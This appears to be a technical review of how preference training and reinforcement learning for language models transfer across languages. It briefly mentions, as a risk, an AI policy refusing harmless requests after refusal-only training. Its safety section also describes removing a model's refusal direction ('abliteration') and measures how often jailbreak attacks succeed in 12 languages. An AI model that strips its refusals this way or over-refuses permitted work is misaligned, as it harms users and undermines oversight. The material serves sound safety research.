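The term 1[y′ = y⁺] is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. For two answers to the same prompt that weren't in the comparison, the first two terms are zero and the last two are the same for both. Their rewards therefore change by the same amount, and the policy learns nothing about which is better.

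Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for a full training run if the hidden states stay fixed, every training answer is a single token, both models can rank all the training comparisons correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. The implicit reward is then exactly 50% accurate on answers that never appeared in training, because it is the same for both answers in every pair and a tie counts as half. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs ranked correctly by the direction that separates the training answers by the widest margin. So the theorem guarantees transfer for the explicit model only if the hidden states of the new answers are arranged along that same direction.

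### Two languages with no words in common

In a toy example, the vocabulary has four words: "yes" and "no" in English, and their Korean equivalents, "ne" and "aniyo". The training data has one comparison, in which "yes" is the better answer to an English question. The test is the same question in Korean.

For the reward model, let the first number in each hidden state represent meaning and the second represent language. The states are (1, 1) for "yes", (−1, 1) for "no", (0.8, −1) for "ne" and (−0.8, −1) for "aniyo". The scoring layer starts at (0, 0), so g is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, one step moves the layer to (1, 0). The language numbers cancel because both training answers were in English.

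For the policy, let β also be 1. The states after the English and Korean questions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. Before training, the policy gives a probability of 45% to each of the two words in the question's language. The table shows the reward model's scores after the step and the policy's probabilities before and after it.

| | yes | no | ne | aniyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
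| Policy, English question | 45% → 66.5% | 45% → 24.5% | 5% → 4.5% | 5% → 4.5% |
| Policy, Korean question | 5% → 7.4% | 5% → 3.3% | 45% → 44.6% | 45% → 44.6% |

The reward model now ranks the Korean answers correctly, although neither word appeared in its training. The policy has improved in English but is still equally likely to answer "ne" or "aniyo". It is also slightly more likely than before to answer a Korean question with an English word.

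Razin and colleagues proved their theorem for unseen tokens, so applying it to unseen languages is an inference. Real training usually changes the hidden states as well, so training on English comparisons can alter how a policy represents Korean. Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their own experiments. Languages also share numbers, names and punctuation, and French and Spanish share many pieces of words with English.

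### Does the theory predict real experiments?

In a simple test, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over answers that disagreed. They then replaced the answers with paraphrases. The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models toward ranking paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement.

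The reason is in the version of the update for longer answers, which adds up a contribution from every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. The contribution of tokens a and b depends on how similar the states before them are, multiplied by:

ρ = 1[a = b] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + Σ π(v | context of a) π(v | context of b)

If "yes" and "certainly" each have a probability of 50% in both contexts, ρ is 0.5 when a and b are the same word and −0.5 when they differ. Training that makes "yes" more likely therefore makes "certainly" less likely, since only one of them can fill the same place in the sentence.

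A Korean word and an English word rarely compete in this way. Each is improbable in the other's context, so all four terms are close to zero. By this formula, English training should harm implicit rewards less on text in another language than on English paraphrases. This fits the translation tests in the previous section, where the implicit rewards were more accurate on French and Spanish translations than on English paraphrases.

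The same tests are harder to reconcile with the idea that dependence on tokens is the main barrier between languages. The explicit models were still more accurate in French and Spanish, but their accuracy fell more when the language changed.

Results from a third kind of reward model add to the doubt. This model is given the prompt and answer, then asked whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of the token "Yes". After the same English training, it was right 71.4% of the time in English, 66.0% in French and 67.2% in Spanish. It was slightly more accurate than the scoring layer in both new languages and kept 75 to 80% of its English lead over guessing. A hidden state can therefore transfer better than the results from a newly trained scoring layer suggest.

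The implicit reward also did better than the scoring layer on some new tasks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test | Scoring layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| General chat | The same mathematics set | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| General chat | Code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

A new language changes the wording of the answers, which is also the main change between one mathematics set and another. The model may also understand the question less well, which makes the shift partly a change of task, like moving from chat to mathematics or code. The theory alone doesn't predict which effect will be larger in Swahili.

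Razin and colleagues ruled out several other causes of the difference. The difference remained when the scoring layer read the average state across the answer's tokens, and when the implicit reward left out the reference model. They also tested the idea that an implicit reward model is worse at judging because it has to learn to write the answers too. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to its start. The implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but the same model wrote no valid routes.

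A model can learn to judge well while its writing stays almost unchanged, even when the same weights do both. An implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while the policy's total probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.5, that factor is about 7.4, so a policy that wrote a correct answer once in a million attempts would still do so fewer than eight times in a million.

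### A correct score is the same in every language

A model that labels sentiment should output "positive" for both "I am happy" and its French translation. If the model has to continue the two sentences instead, the correct outputs share almost no words. Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, call the share of parallel sentences with the same correct output the label overlap. It is 100% for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. For summaries in five languages, it was 0.13%, mostly from numbers and names.

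A reward model's task is close to classification, because the better of two answers should usually still be better after translation. If skills transfer more easily when the correct output doesn't change with the language, judging should transfer more easily than open-ended writing. A policy should also transfer well on tasks that require the same output in every language.

Li and Murray trained mT5-base, a small multilingual model, on English tasks and measured how similar its internal states were for a sentence and its translation. Training made the states more similar. Greater similarity correlated with better transfer on two classification tasks (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91) and worse transfer on three writing tasks (−0.33 to −0.39). If a model's states no longer distinguish a French article from an English one, the model can still classify the French article but may summarise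 it in English.

Li and Murray compared only four target languages, so the correlations are suggestive at best. As a more direct test, they trained on two languages while keeping the total number of examples the same, and this kept the states further apart. Adding Chinese to English improved titles in Spanish, German and French by 2.1 to 2.4 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference texts. But adding German to English made titles worse in Spanish and French. Li and Murray suggest that a more distant language keeps the states apart better. Practice at writing in two scripts could also have helped, independently of any effect on the states.

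### Forgetting how to write, or which language to use?

Earlier work found that training on English could stop a multilingual model from writing in other languages. In *Towards Zero-Shot Multilingual Synthetic Question and Answer Generation for Cross-Lingual Reading Comprehension* (2020), Shakeri, Kale and colleagues trained mT5 to write questions about English passages. When they gave it Spanish or Arabic passages, it wrote mostly in English, though the questions often made sense.

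They then mixed in one gap-filling example from unlabelled multilingual text for every ten question-writing examples. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely the model's questions matched human-written ones.

| Training | English | Spanish | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions only | 23.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| With unlabelled multilingual text | 25.0 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

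The added text covered nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish and Korean, but none of the four non-English languages in the table. A small amount of Finnish can't teach a model to write Spanish. The model must have kept its Spanish from pretraining and lost only the tendency to use it, so "forgetting" is a slightly misleading term.

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) trained mT5 on English summaries and tested it in other languages. Larger models wrote in the right language more often, and so did models with fewer trained weights. When they trained all the weights, the smallest model never wrote in Russian on the Russian test, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, did so 57.5% of the time. When they froze the model and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, the figures rose to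 10.1% and 84.4%. The frozen model did worse than the fully trained one in English but better in Thai.

Longer sequences of trained vectors helped the model learn to summarise, but past a certain length they also made it write so much English that its summaries in other languages got worse. Mixing in unlabelled text, even at 1% of the training examples, greatly reduced the problem. Even so, the best results without target-language summaries were 5.8 to 12.8 points below those of a model trained on summaries in all the languages, so writing in the wrong language was not the only difficulty.

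If English training removed a reward model's ability to write Thai, the model could still rank Thai answers just as accurately, as long as its hidden states kept the information about them. Results on how models learn new languages support this separation between understanding a language and writing it. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) taught Llama 2 7B Javanese and Sundanese while training only some of its 32 layers. To translate words into the new language, the model needed training in its last layers. Training ten of them was enough for high accuracy, while training ten early layers did nothing. To translate out of the new language, the model mainly needed training in its early layers.

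A policy has to both read and write the language, while a reward model mostly has to read it. The two abilities aren't fully separate, because a reward model's scoring layer uses the output of the last layer, so damage there could affect its scores too. Salim and colleagues studied language learning, and no one seems to have repeated their test with preference training.

### Language confusion in newer models

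Chat models trained to answer in many languages still sometimes use the wrong one. Marchisio and colleagues measured this "language confusion" in 2024. According to *OLA* (2026), they found that models sometimes used the wrong language for a whole response, a sentence or a single word, even when the instructions named the right one. *TLPO* (2026) reports that, in the same study, multilingual instruction tuning and examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Language confusion is more common in low-resource languages, according to *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025).

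*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) suggests that the model can usually identify which language it should be writing. Confusion was rare, and when it occurred, a token in the right language was typically among the five most likely. The paper points to an imbalance in the output vectors, which tend to be longer for high-resource languages. A token's raw score is the product of its vector's length, the hidden state's length and the cosine of the angle between them. If the state has length 10 and both cosines are 0.5, vectors of length 1 and 1.2 give scores of 5 and 6. The token with the longer vector is then 2.7 times as likely, even though both vectors are at the same angle to the state. This bias has no direct counterpart in a reward model, which uses a single scoring vector for all languages.

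Being good at many languages doesn't keep a model from answering in the wrong one, and a model that can write fluent Hindi has more opportunity to write it when it shouldn't. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) gave five models English questions along with a sentence in another language that told them to ignore that sentence. The strongest multilingual model was the most easily drawn into answering in the other language.

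Reinforcement learning can make a model answer in the wrong language much more often, as with the 30-billion-parameter model that began answering most Indian-language questions in English. A reward model can also favour the wrong language, but this cannot affect its choice when all the answers it compares are in Hindi.

### Training can reinforce only what the policy writes

In online training, a policy improves by producing good answers and becoming more likely to repeat them. If it writes a good answer with probability p, the chance that a group of n answers contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a policy writes a good English answer 20% of the time and a good Swahili answer 1% of the time. With eight answers per prompt, 83% of the English groups contain a good one, but only 8% of the Swahili groups do. With 64 answers, the Swahili figure rises to 47%, but generating them takes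 eight times as much compute.

A reward model only has to judge the answers it is given. It may give a high score to a good Swahili answer from the start, while a policy trained on its scores learns slowly because it so rarely writes one. If this explanation is right, the gap between judging and writing should be widest in languages the policy writes badly. Prompts in the target language should also help, since a policy given only English prompts normally writes no Swahili during training.

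Two earlier results are consistent with this explanation. Training in Swahili improved performance on Swahili puzzles almost twice as much as training in English did, while for French the difference was small. The Norwegian policy stopped replying in English after it was trained on Norwegian prompts.

Chat is a partial exception. Dang and colleagues trained a chat policy online in five languages, and it improved at least as much in 18 unseen languages as in those five. Their base model had already been trained on supervised examples in all 23 languages, so it probably wrote acceptable answers in each from the start. If so, online training in a particular language may matter much less.

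### Which explanations survive the objections?

One objection is that models often write well in a language they judge badly. In the DPO policy that Yang and colleagues tested, writing seemed to carry over to other languages much better than judging. The Norwegian policies wrote fluently even when the judges that trained them did not write fluently themselves. Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at writing and very little at comparing answers, so we have no reason to expect judging to always be easier.

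This objection rules out any explanation based only on judging being easier than writing. It is weaker against explanations of how training carries over. The Norwegian result even supports the explanation based on exploration, since the policy could already write good Norwegian and training only had to make it do so more often.

Yang and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the token-based explanation. If English training had left the relative probabilities of Spanish answers unchanged, the policy's Spanish couldn't have improved. A broad change in style may have carried over through the hidden states. The policy's longer answers, for example, could raise its win rate without helping it choose between two of its own answers.

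The other objection is that policies transfer well in mathematics. This fits the explanation based on output, because the final answer is the same number in every language and the policy can often work through the problem in English. In Li and Murray's terms, the label overlap is close to 100%, as it is for a reward model. The model that drifted into English likewise made its gains in Indian languages mainly on tasks where the answer was a number or a letter. The explanation based on exploration is also consistent with this, since most of these models could already solve some of the problems, and transfer was weakest in languages such as Swahili.

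English-only RLOO is the hardest case for both surviving explanations. Dang and colleagues gave the policy no prompts in the other 22 languages, yet its open-ended answers in them improved nearly as much as its answers in English. Neither the demands of output nor a lack of practice seems to have limited transfer much. The most likely reason is that training changed internal states that the languages share, which means a policy can sometimes transfer in much the same way as a reward model.

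## Which languages must the training data for a policy cover?

A policy needs pretraining text, and usually some supervised examples, in every language it will write. Most of its preference labels can come from English or another well-resourced language. Optimisation prompts from those languages also work for many reasoning and chat tasks, but they are less reliable for safety and for low-resource languages.

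| Data | What another language can supply, on present evidence |
|---|---|
| Preference labels | Most of them, unless the reward model reads the target language badly |
| Optimisation prompts | Many of those for reasoning and chat, fewer for refusals and low-resource languages |
| Supervised examples | Worked reasoning, but not ordinary answers |
| Pretraining text | Very little, though machine translation can add some |

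### Scoring quality in one language only

Foreign preference labels worked about as well as native ones in the summarisation experiments of Wu and colleagues. *ExTrans* (Wang, Meng and Zhou, 2025) went further and scored translation quality in only one direction, from English into Chinese. Its policy, Qwen2.5-7B, translated literary passages between 11 languages. For the English-to-Chinese passages, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 also produced a translation, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the two versions. The policy earned from 1 point for a significantly worse translation to 5 for a significantly better one. Its reward for these passages also included an automatic quality estimate and a rating of its reasoning.

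In the other translation directions, the reward depended only on whether the output had the right format and was in the right language. Wang, Meng and Zhou avoided quality scores because they are expensive and earlier work found that DeepSeek's judgements match human ones less well outside Chinese–English translation.

The policy was trained with GRPO on about 19,000 English-to-Chinese prompts and only 50 prompts in each of 89 other directions. It can't learn much about quality from those 50 prompts. If all eight translations in a group pass both checks, their scores are equal and the policy learns nothing. If one is in the wrong language, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, so the prompts mainly stop the policy from translating into the wrong language.

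The table gives GPT-4o's scores out of 100 for literary translation from English.

| Target language | Original model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 66.2 | 73.0 | 80.4 |
| Arabic | 34.0 | 48.1 | 61.3 |
| Korean | 37.8 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
| German | 52.7 | 56.0 | 65.2 |
| Czech | 29.6 | 32.8 | 37.8 |

Reinforcement learning added 7.4 points in Chinese and an average of 8.6 points in the nine other target languages. With Russian as the source, it added 6.5 points in Chinese and an average of 5.9 in the others. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to write better in languages where nobody scores its writing.

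However, these languages were not strictly unseen, because the supervised stage included 8,000 examples outside English-to-Chinese, with reasoning and translations from DeepSeek-R1. Wang, Meng and Zhou also did not train a policy on the English-to-Chinese prompts alone, so some of the gain may come from the format and language checks. Czech remained below half of OpenAI's o1-preview score (77.7), which suggests that a borrowed quality score can't make up for weak Czech in the base model.

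### Safety pairs in one language or twelve

Refusal training seems to need wider language coverage. The main evidence comes from RefusEU, a dataset that Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani introduced in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. It contains harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected compliant answer. Language models wrote the prompts separately in each language, covering 14 kinds of crime and ten styles of attack.

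The researchers started from "abliterated" versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. These models mostly no longer refuse, because someone found the average difference between their internal states on harmful and harmless instructions and removed that direction. The researchers trained them to refuse again, using DPO on four mixtures with 2,889 pairs per language. The "higher-resource" mixture contained English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

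In the table, "attacks" is the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, and "right language" is the percentage of answers in the language of the prompt. Fluency is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to separate, harmless prompts. All figures are averages over the 12 languages, recalculated from the individual results because some of the paper's printed averages don't match them.

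| Training mixture | Pairs | 8B attacks | 8B right language | 8B fluency | 70B attacks | 70B fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated) | – | 59.4 | 90.9 | 3.18 | 67.9 | 4.19 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 68.2 | 3.37 | 5.1 | 4.56 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 80.9 | 3.32 | 2.9 | 4.71 |
| All but English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 70.1 | – | 2.0 | 4.20 |
| Balanced, all 12 | 34,668 | 3.5 | 68.5 | 3.39 | 0.5 | 4.51 |

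The 70B model answered in the right language almost every time with every mixture. The 8B model's fluency after training without English is missing because the published scores for the six higher-resource languages repeat those for another measure.

Krasnodębska and colleagues base their conclusion that English training data is insufficient mainly on the 70B results. After English-only training, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time in the six higher-resource languages but 9.1% in the other six (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). The rate in Slovenian was 19.8%. Balanced training cut the average for the second group to 0.8%.

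In those six languages, English training still achieved 88% of the reduction that balanced training did, measured by the transfer ratio used earlier to compare reward models and policies. That would be excellent for a chat model, but it is poor for safety because attacks would succeed about 12 times as often as after balanced training.

For the smaller model, by contrast, English-only training left fewer successful attacks than balanced training, both overall and in the six lower-resource languages (3.3% against 6.0%). In the published results, balanced training was safest only for the 70B model, although NASK, the Polish research institute behind the dataset, states on the project page that it was safest at both sizes.

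Some of the 8B model's apparently safe answers were in the wrong language. After English-only training, it answered just 23.4% of the Slovak prompts in Slovak. The attack rate counts a refusal as safe even if the user can't read it.

The balanced mixture also had 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so its advantage on the 70B model could come from wider language coverage or simply from more training. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model separately on each of the 11 other languages, which keeps the number of pairs equal. The table shows some of those runs, with results averaged over all 12 test languages.

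| Training language | Successful attacks (%) | Answers in the right language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 | 68.2 |
| French | 3.5 | 49.5 |
| Italian | 10.8 | 88.7 |
| Lithuanian | 15.1 | 43.7 |
| Latvian | 20.8 | 59.7 |

English was the best single training language. For Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian, training in English worked better than training in the tested language itself. The paper reports better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, but relatedness can't be the main factor. Lithuanian and Latvian are each other's closest relatives in the set, yet the attack rate in Lithuanian was 18.0% after training in Latvian and 3.4% after training in English.

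Covering every language is therefore a sensible precaution for a large model, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from coverage. A direct test would be to train the 70B model on 2,889 pairs spread over all 12 languages, about 240 in each, and compare it with the English-only run.

Ordinary chat and reasoning seem to need training data in fewer languages. Five languages were enough for Dang and colleagues' chat policy. English alone was nearly enough for Dobler and colleagues' puzzles in French, but not in Swahili.

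### Worked reasoning travels, but ordinary answers are still needed

Supervised examples can teach a policy both what to do and which language to do it in. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two functions. It trained a small model to reason in the language of the user's prompt, using three kinds of data: worked reasoning in English, machine-translated reasoning in other languages, and questions and answers without reasoning.

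In one experiment, 10% of the training data was reasoning translated into ten languages, and the rest was English reasoning. On school mathematics in languages with no translated reasoning, the model reasoned in the user's language 46% of the time and got 49% of the answers right. When ordinary multilingual examples replaced a tenth of the data, those figures rose to 89% and 67%. The best share of ordinary examples was 20 to 30%. At around 40%, the model increasingly skipped its reasoning.

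These ordinary examples did cover the tested languages, so a developer can use reasoning examples from other languages as long as the policy still has the cheaper, ordinary examples in the target language.

Training on translated reasoning in more languages also helped. Models trained on one language besides English reasoned in the user's language on 14% of the mathematics problems in unseen languages. This rose to 35% with two languages and 60% with ten. Accuracy hardly changed, so the extra languages mainly taught the model to follow the user's language.

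Adding more English reasoning data raised accuracy in mathematics but did almost nothing for open-ended writing, where a tenth of the English data worked as well as all of it. More English mathematics data is therefore unlikely to improve a model's Hindi essays.

### When the policy can barely write the language

A policy may need supervised examples in a language such as Tibetan before reinforcement learning can start. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 examples so that it could produce usable text. They then used GRPO on about 90,000 more examples of translation between Tibetan and Chinese and, in a separate run, on about 15,000 Tibetan headlines.

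Their reward measures how close an output is in meaning to a reference answer:

R = 1.5 · max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)) + L

Here s is the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the meaning of the two texts, τ is a minimum similarity, and L is 1 if the output keeps to the right script and 0 if it mixes languages. With τ at 0.5, an output with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1.9 if it keeps to the right script and 0.9 if it mixes languages. With a reward that combined similarity and word overlap, removing the script term cut the average similarity from 0.62 to 0.23.

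The method still needs a reference for every prompt, so it does not reduce the number of Tibetan examples needed. But it lets the policy find its own wording instead of copying the reference. A comparison model was trained to imitate all the same examples. The judge was GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, judge's preference (%) | 59.2 | 33.5 |
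| Translation, similarity to reference | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Chinese reading after translation training | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines, judge's preference (%) | 35.1 | 51.2 |
| Headlines, similarity to reference | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Chinese reading after headline training | 44.2 | 45.1 |

The supervised model translated better than the model trained with reinforcement learning, even by the kind of similarity that the second model was directly rewarded for. But it scored 5.2 points lower on CMRC, a Chinese reading test. When the task was writing headlines, where many different wordings are good, the judge preferred the reinforcement learning model's output, and the two models' reading scores were close.

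A developer who needs a Tibetan translator would reasonably choose the supervised model, while one adding Tibetan to a general assistant might accept worse translation to keep more of the model's Chinese. But supervised training used a learning rate 40 times as high and made three passes through the data instead of one, so a supervised run with a lower rate and fewer passes might also have kept more Chinese. No Tibetan speakers checked the judge's preferences, which is a serious gap because most models handle Tibetan badly.

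Training on one Tibetan task helped with another. After only 1,000 headline examples, the original model reached a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.55 for the supervised translator and 0.57 for the translator trained with reinforcement learning. So the training data doesn't have to cover every task, as long as it includes some examples in the language.

### What recent models put in the mixture

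Developers often keep a large share of English in post-training data. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a supervised corpus that is 60% English, 20% multilingual and 20% code, mathematics and science. The developers had several open models answer each instruction and used one reward model to pick the best response.

The training data for Cohere's Tiny Aya models is spread more widely across languages. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model on 70 languages and released one version with globally balanced instruction tuning and three that specialise in groups of regions. Mofakhami and colleagues then built their reasoning model on the Tiny Aya base. They collected about 4.9 million ordinary examples in 67 languages and 2.2 million English reasoning examples, but mostly no more than 5,000 translated reasoning examples in each of 44 languages.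 The model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time on each of their six benchmarks.

A model can still be weak in a language that its training data covers. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared Tiny Aya with other models of up to nine billion parameters. Tiny Aya's performance was strongly skewed towards high-resource languages and was worse than expected in low- and mid-resource ones. Balancing the languages in instruction tuning may not undo an imbalance from pretraining.

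Some developers try to correct the imbalance before post-training. In *Marco-MoE* (2026), the data for the last of four pretraining stages is at least 52% translated questions, instructions and mathematics, and another 10% is synthetic multiple-choice questions about particular regions. In a test on ten billion tokens, adding the synthetic cultural data improved results on local knowledge, which translated English text would rarely contain.

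The Marco-MoE mixture also makes it harder to separate pretraining from supervised training. A language can be missing from the supervised stage even though the model already read thousands of translated instructions in it during pretraining.

Developers chose these mixtures, but no published comparison supports most of the shares. The mixtures are a reasonable starting point but weak evidence that 60% English, for example, is better than 40%.

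### The cost of translated prompts and answers

Translating prompts is usually safer than translating answers, as the Norwegian experiments of Samuel and colleagues suggest. This is because the policy learns to imitate the answers, while the prompts are only its input.

Translated prompts can still be faulty. An instruction to write in capital letters makes no sense in Thai, which has none, and a 50-word limit may be much tighter in one language than another. Before translation, Mofakhami and colleagues removed prompts with exact word counts, length limits or rules about capitals and formatting. They also removed examples whose reasoning discussed translation or named a target language. For example, an English explanation of the French word for "bread" can become nonsense when translated into French.

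Long reasoning takes the most tokens to translate. If a prompt has 100 tokens and its reasoning has 10,000, translating 50,000 prompts takes 5 million tokens and translating their reasoning takes 500 million. Longer text is also more likely to contain a translation error. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, a five-sentence prompt has a 95% chance of containing none, but a 200-sentence solution has only a 13% chance. This is a good reason to translate the reasoning for a few thousand problems and use English reasoning for the rest.

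Writing data directly in each language avoids only some of these problems. A researcher on the RefusEU team reviewed 100 pairs per language, after machine translation into English. All the preferred answers were safe refusals, but the rejected answer was dangerous in 96 of the Polish pairs and only 57 of the German ones. A pair with a harmless rejected answer may teach the policy to refuse more often without teaching it what is dangerous. Equal numbers of pairs therefore did not give every language equally good data.

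### The cost of one reward scale

A reward model's scores may not be comparable across languages, so a developer who uses one reward model for 20 languages should compare answers to the same prompt in the same language. EuroLLM's developers chose the best answer to each instruction, which avoids the problem when the candidate answers share a language. A developer can also set a quota for each language to fix the mix of languages in advance.

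Online training has a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 6 for answers to an English prompt but only 2 for answers to a Telugu prompt, because the model processes Telugu less well. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, English prompts produce updates about three times as strong as Telugu prompts do. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates equal, but it also magnifies any noise in the Telugu scores.

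The division helps Telugu catch up if Telugu speakers mostly agree with the reward model's rankings. But if the rankings are little better than guesses, the division trains the policy strongly on noise. The developer would then do better to check only the format and language of Telugu answers, as Wang, Meng and Zhou did.

### Dividing 50,000 prompts among 20 languages

Suppose a developer has 50,000 optimisation prompts to divide among English, 14 other well-resourced languages and five low-resource ones. The base model has some pretraining text and supervised examples in all 20. An equal split of 2,500 prompts per language is the best choice for only one of the three aims below. The exact numbers are a judgement, since no one has tested these splits.

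| Aim | English | 14 other well-resourced languages | Five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20,000 | 1,000 each | 3,200 each |
| Safety | 2,500 | 2,500 each | 2,500 each |
| Fluent open-ended answers | 5,000 | 5,000 in each of four, 1,000 in each of ten | 3,000 each |

For reasoning, English gets the largest share of the prompts because training on English prompts hurt performance on hard mathematics the least in Dobler and colleagues' experiments. Languages like French can get most of their gain from training in other languages, so their 1,000 prompts each mainly keep the policy answering in the user's language. Low-resource languages get more prompts because they gain less from training in other languages.

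Those extra prompts are useful only if the policy sometimes solves them. If it makes eight attempts at each problem and 1% succeed, it would learn from only about 250 of the 3,200 Swahili prompts in one pass. If the problems were easier and 20% of attempts succeeded, it would learn from about 2,660. Easier problems or more supervised examples would help far more than another thousand hard prompts.

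The developer should test the reasoning policy on hard mathematics in English, new kinds of problems in the low-resource languages, and reading-comprehension questions that require written answers. A drop in the English score would suggest too little English data or too much training on easy problems. If the policy answers Hindi questions in English, the developer should add a language check to its rewards, as in the Indic study by Raj and colleagues.

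For safety, the equal split is sensible because attackers can exploit a single weak language. It is also close to RefusEU's 2,889 pairs per language. But the data should include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, perhaps 1,000 of the 2,500 in each language. RefusEU's preferred answers are all refusals, so training on them alone could teach a policy to refuse everything, and such a policy would still have an attack rate of zero.

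The safety tests should therefore measure successful attacks, refusals of harmless requests and the language of the reply, in all 20 languages and in a few others. The tests need many prompts. If the true attack rate is 5%, a test with 100 prompts has a margin of error of about four points, so it could easily miss a doubling of that rate. With 1,400 prompts, as in RefusEU, the margin is about one point.

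For open-ended answers, most of the prompts can be in five well-resourced languages, including English, because online chat training transferred well from five languages in Dang and colleagues' experiment. English gets 10%, about the share that stopped the Indic policy from answering English questions in Indian scripts. The low-resource languages get 3,000 prompts each so that the policy is trained to write in those languages. Native speakers should write as many of these prompts as possible, since translated prompts mostly contain questions that English speakers ask.

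Native speakers should also compare the new policy's answers with the old one's, rating fluency and usefulness separately. Mathematics scores would be a poor substitute, because a model can be better at mathematics but much worse at writing. Mofakhami and colleagues tested M-Thinker-7B, which other researchers had trained with mathematical rewards in five languages. Outside English, it scored 32.6% on hard mathematics and 30 out of 100 on open-ended writing. Their own model, half the size, scored 11.1% on the mathematics and 86 on the writing. The two models have different base models, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

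Whatever the aim, a small pilot can test a split of prompts across languages before the developer uses the whole budget. The developer would train one policy on a tenth of the prompts, then train another on the same number with one low-resource language removed and its prompts divided among the rest. If performance in the removed language improves nearly as much in the second run, the developer can use its prompts for other languages. The pilot should repeat this test with a well-resourced language that has no close relative in the mixture, because transfer from Spanish to Portuguese is weak evidence of transfer to Korean.
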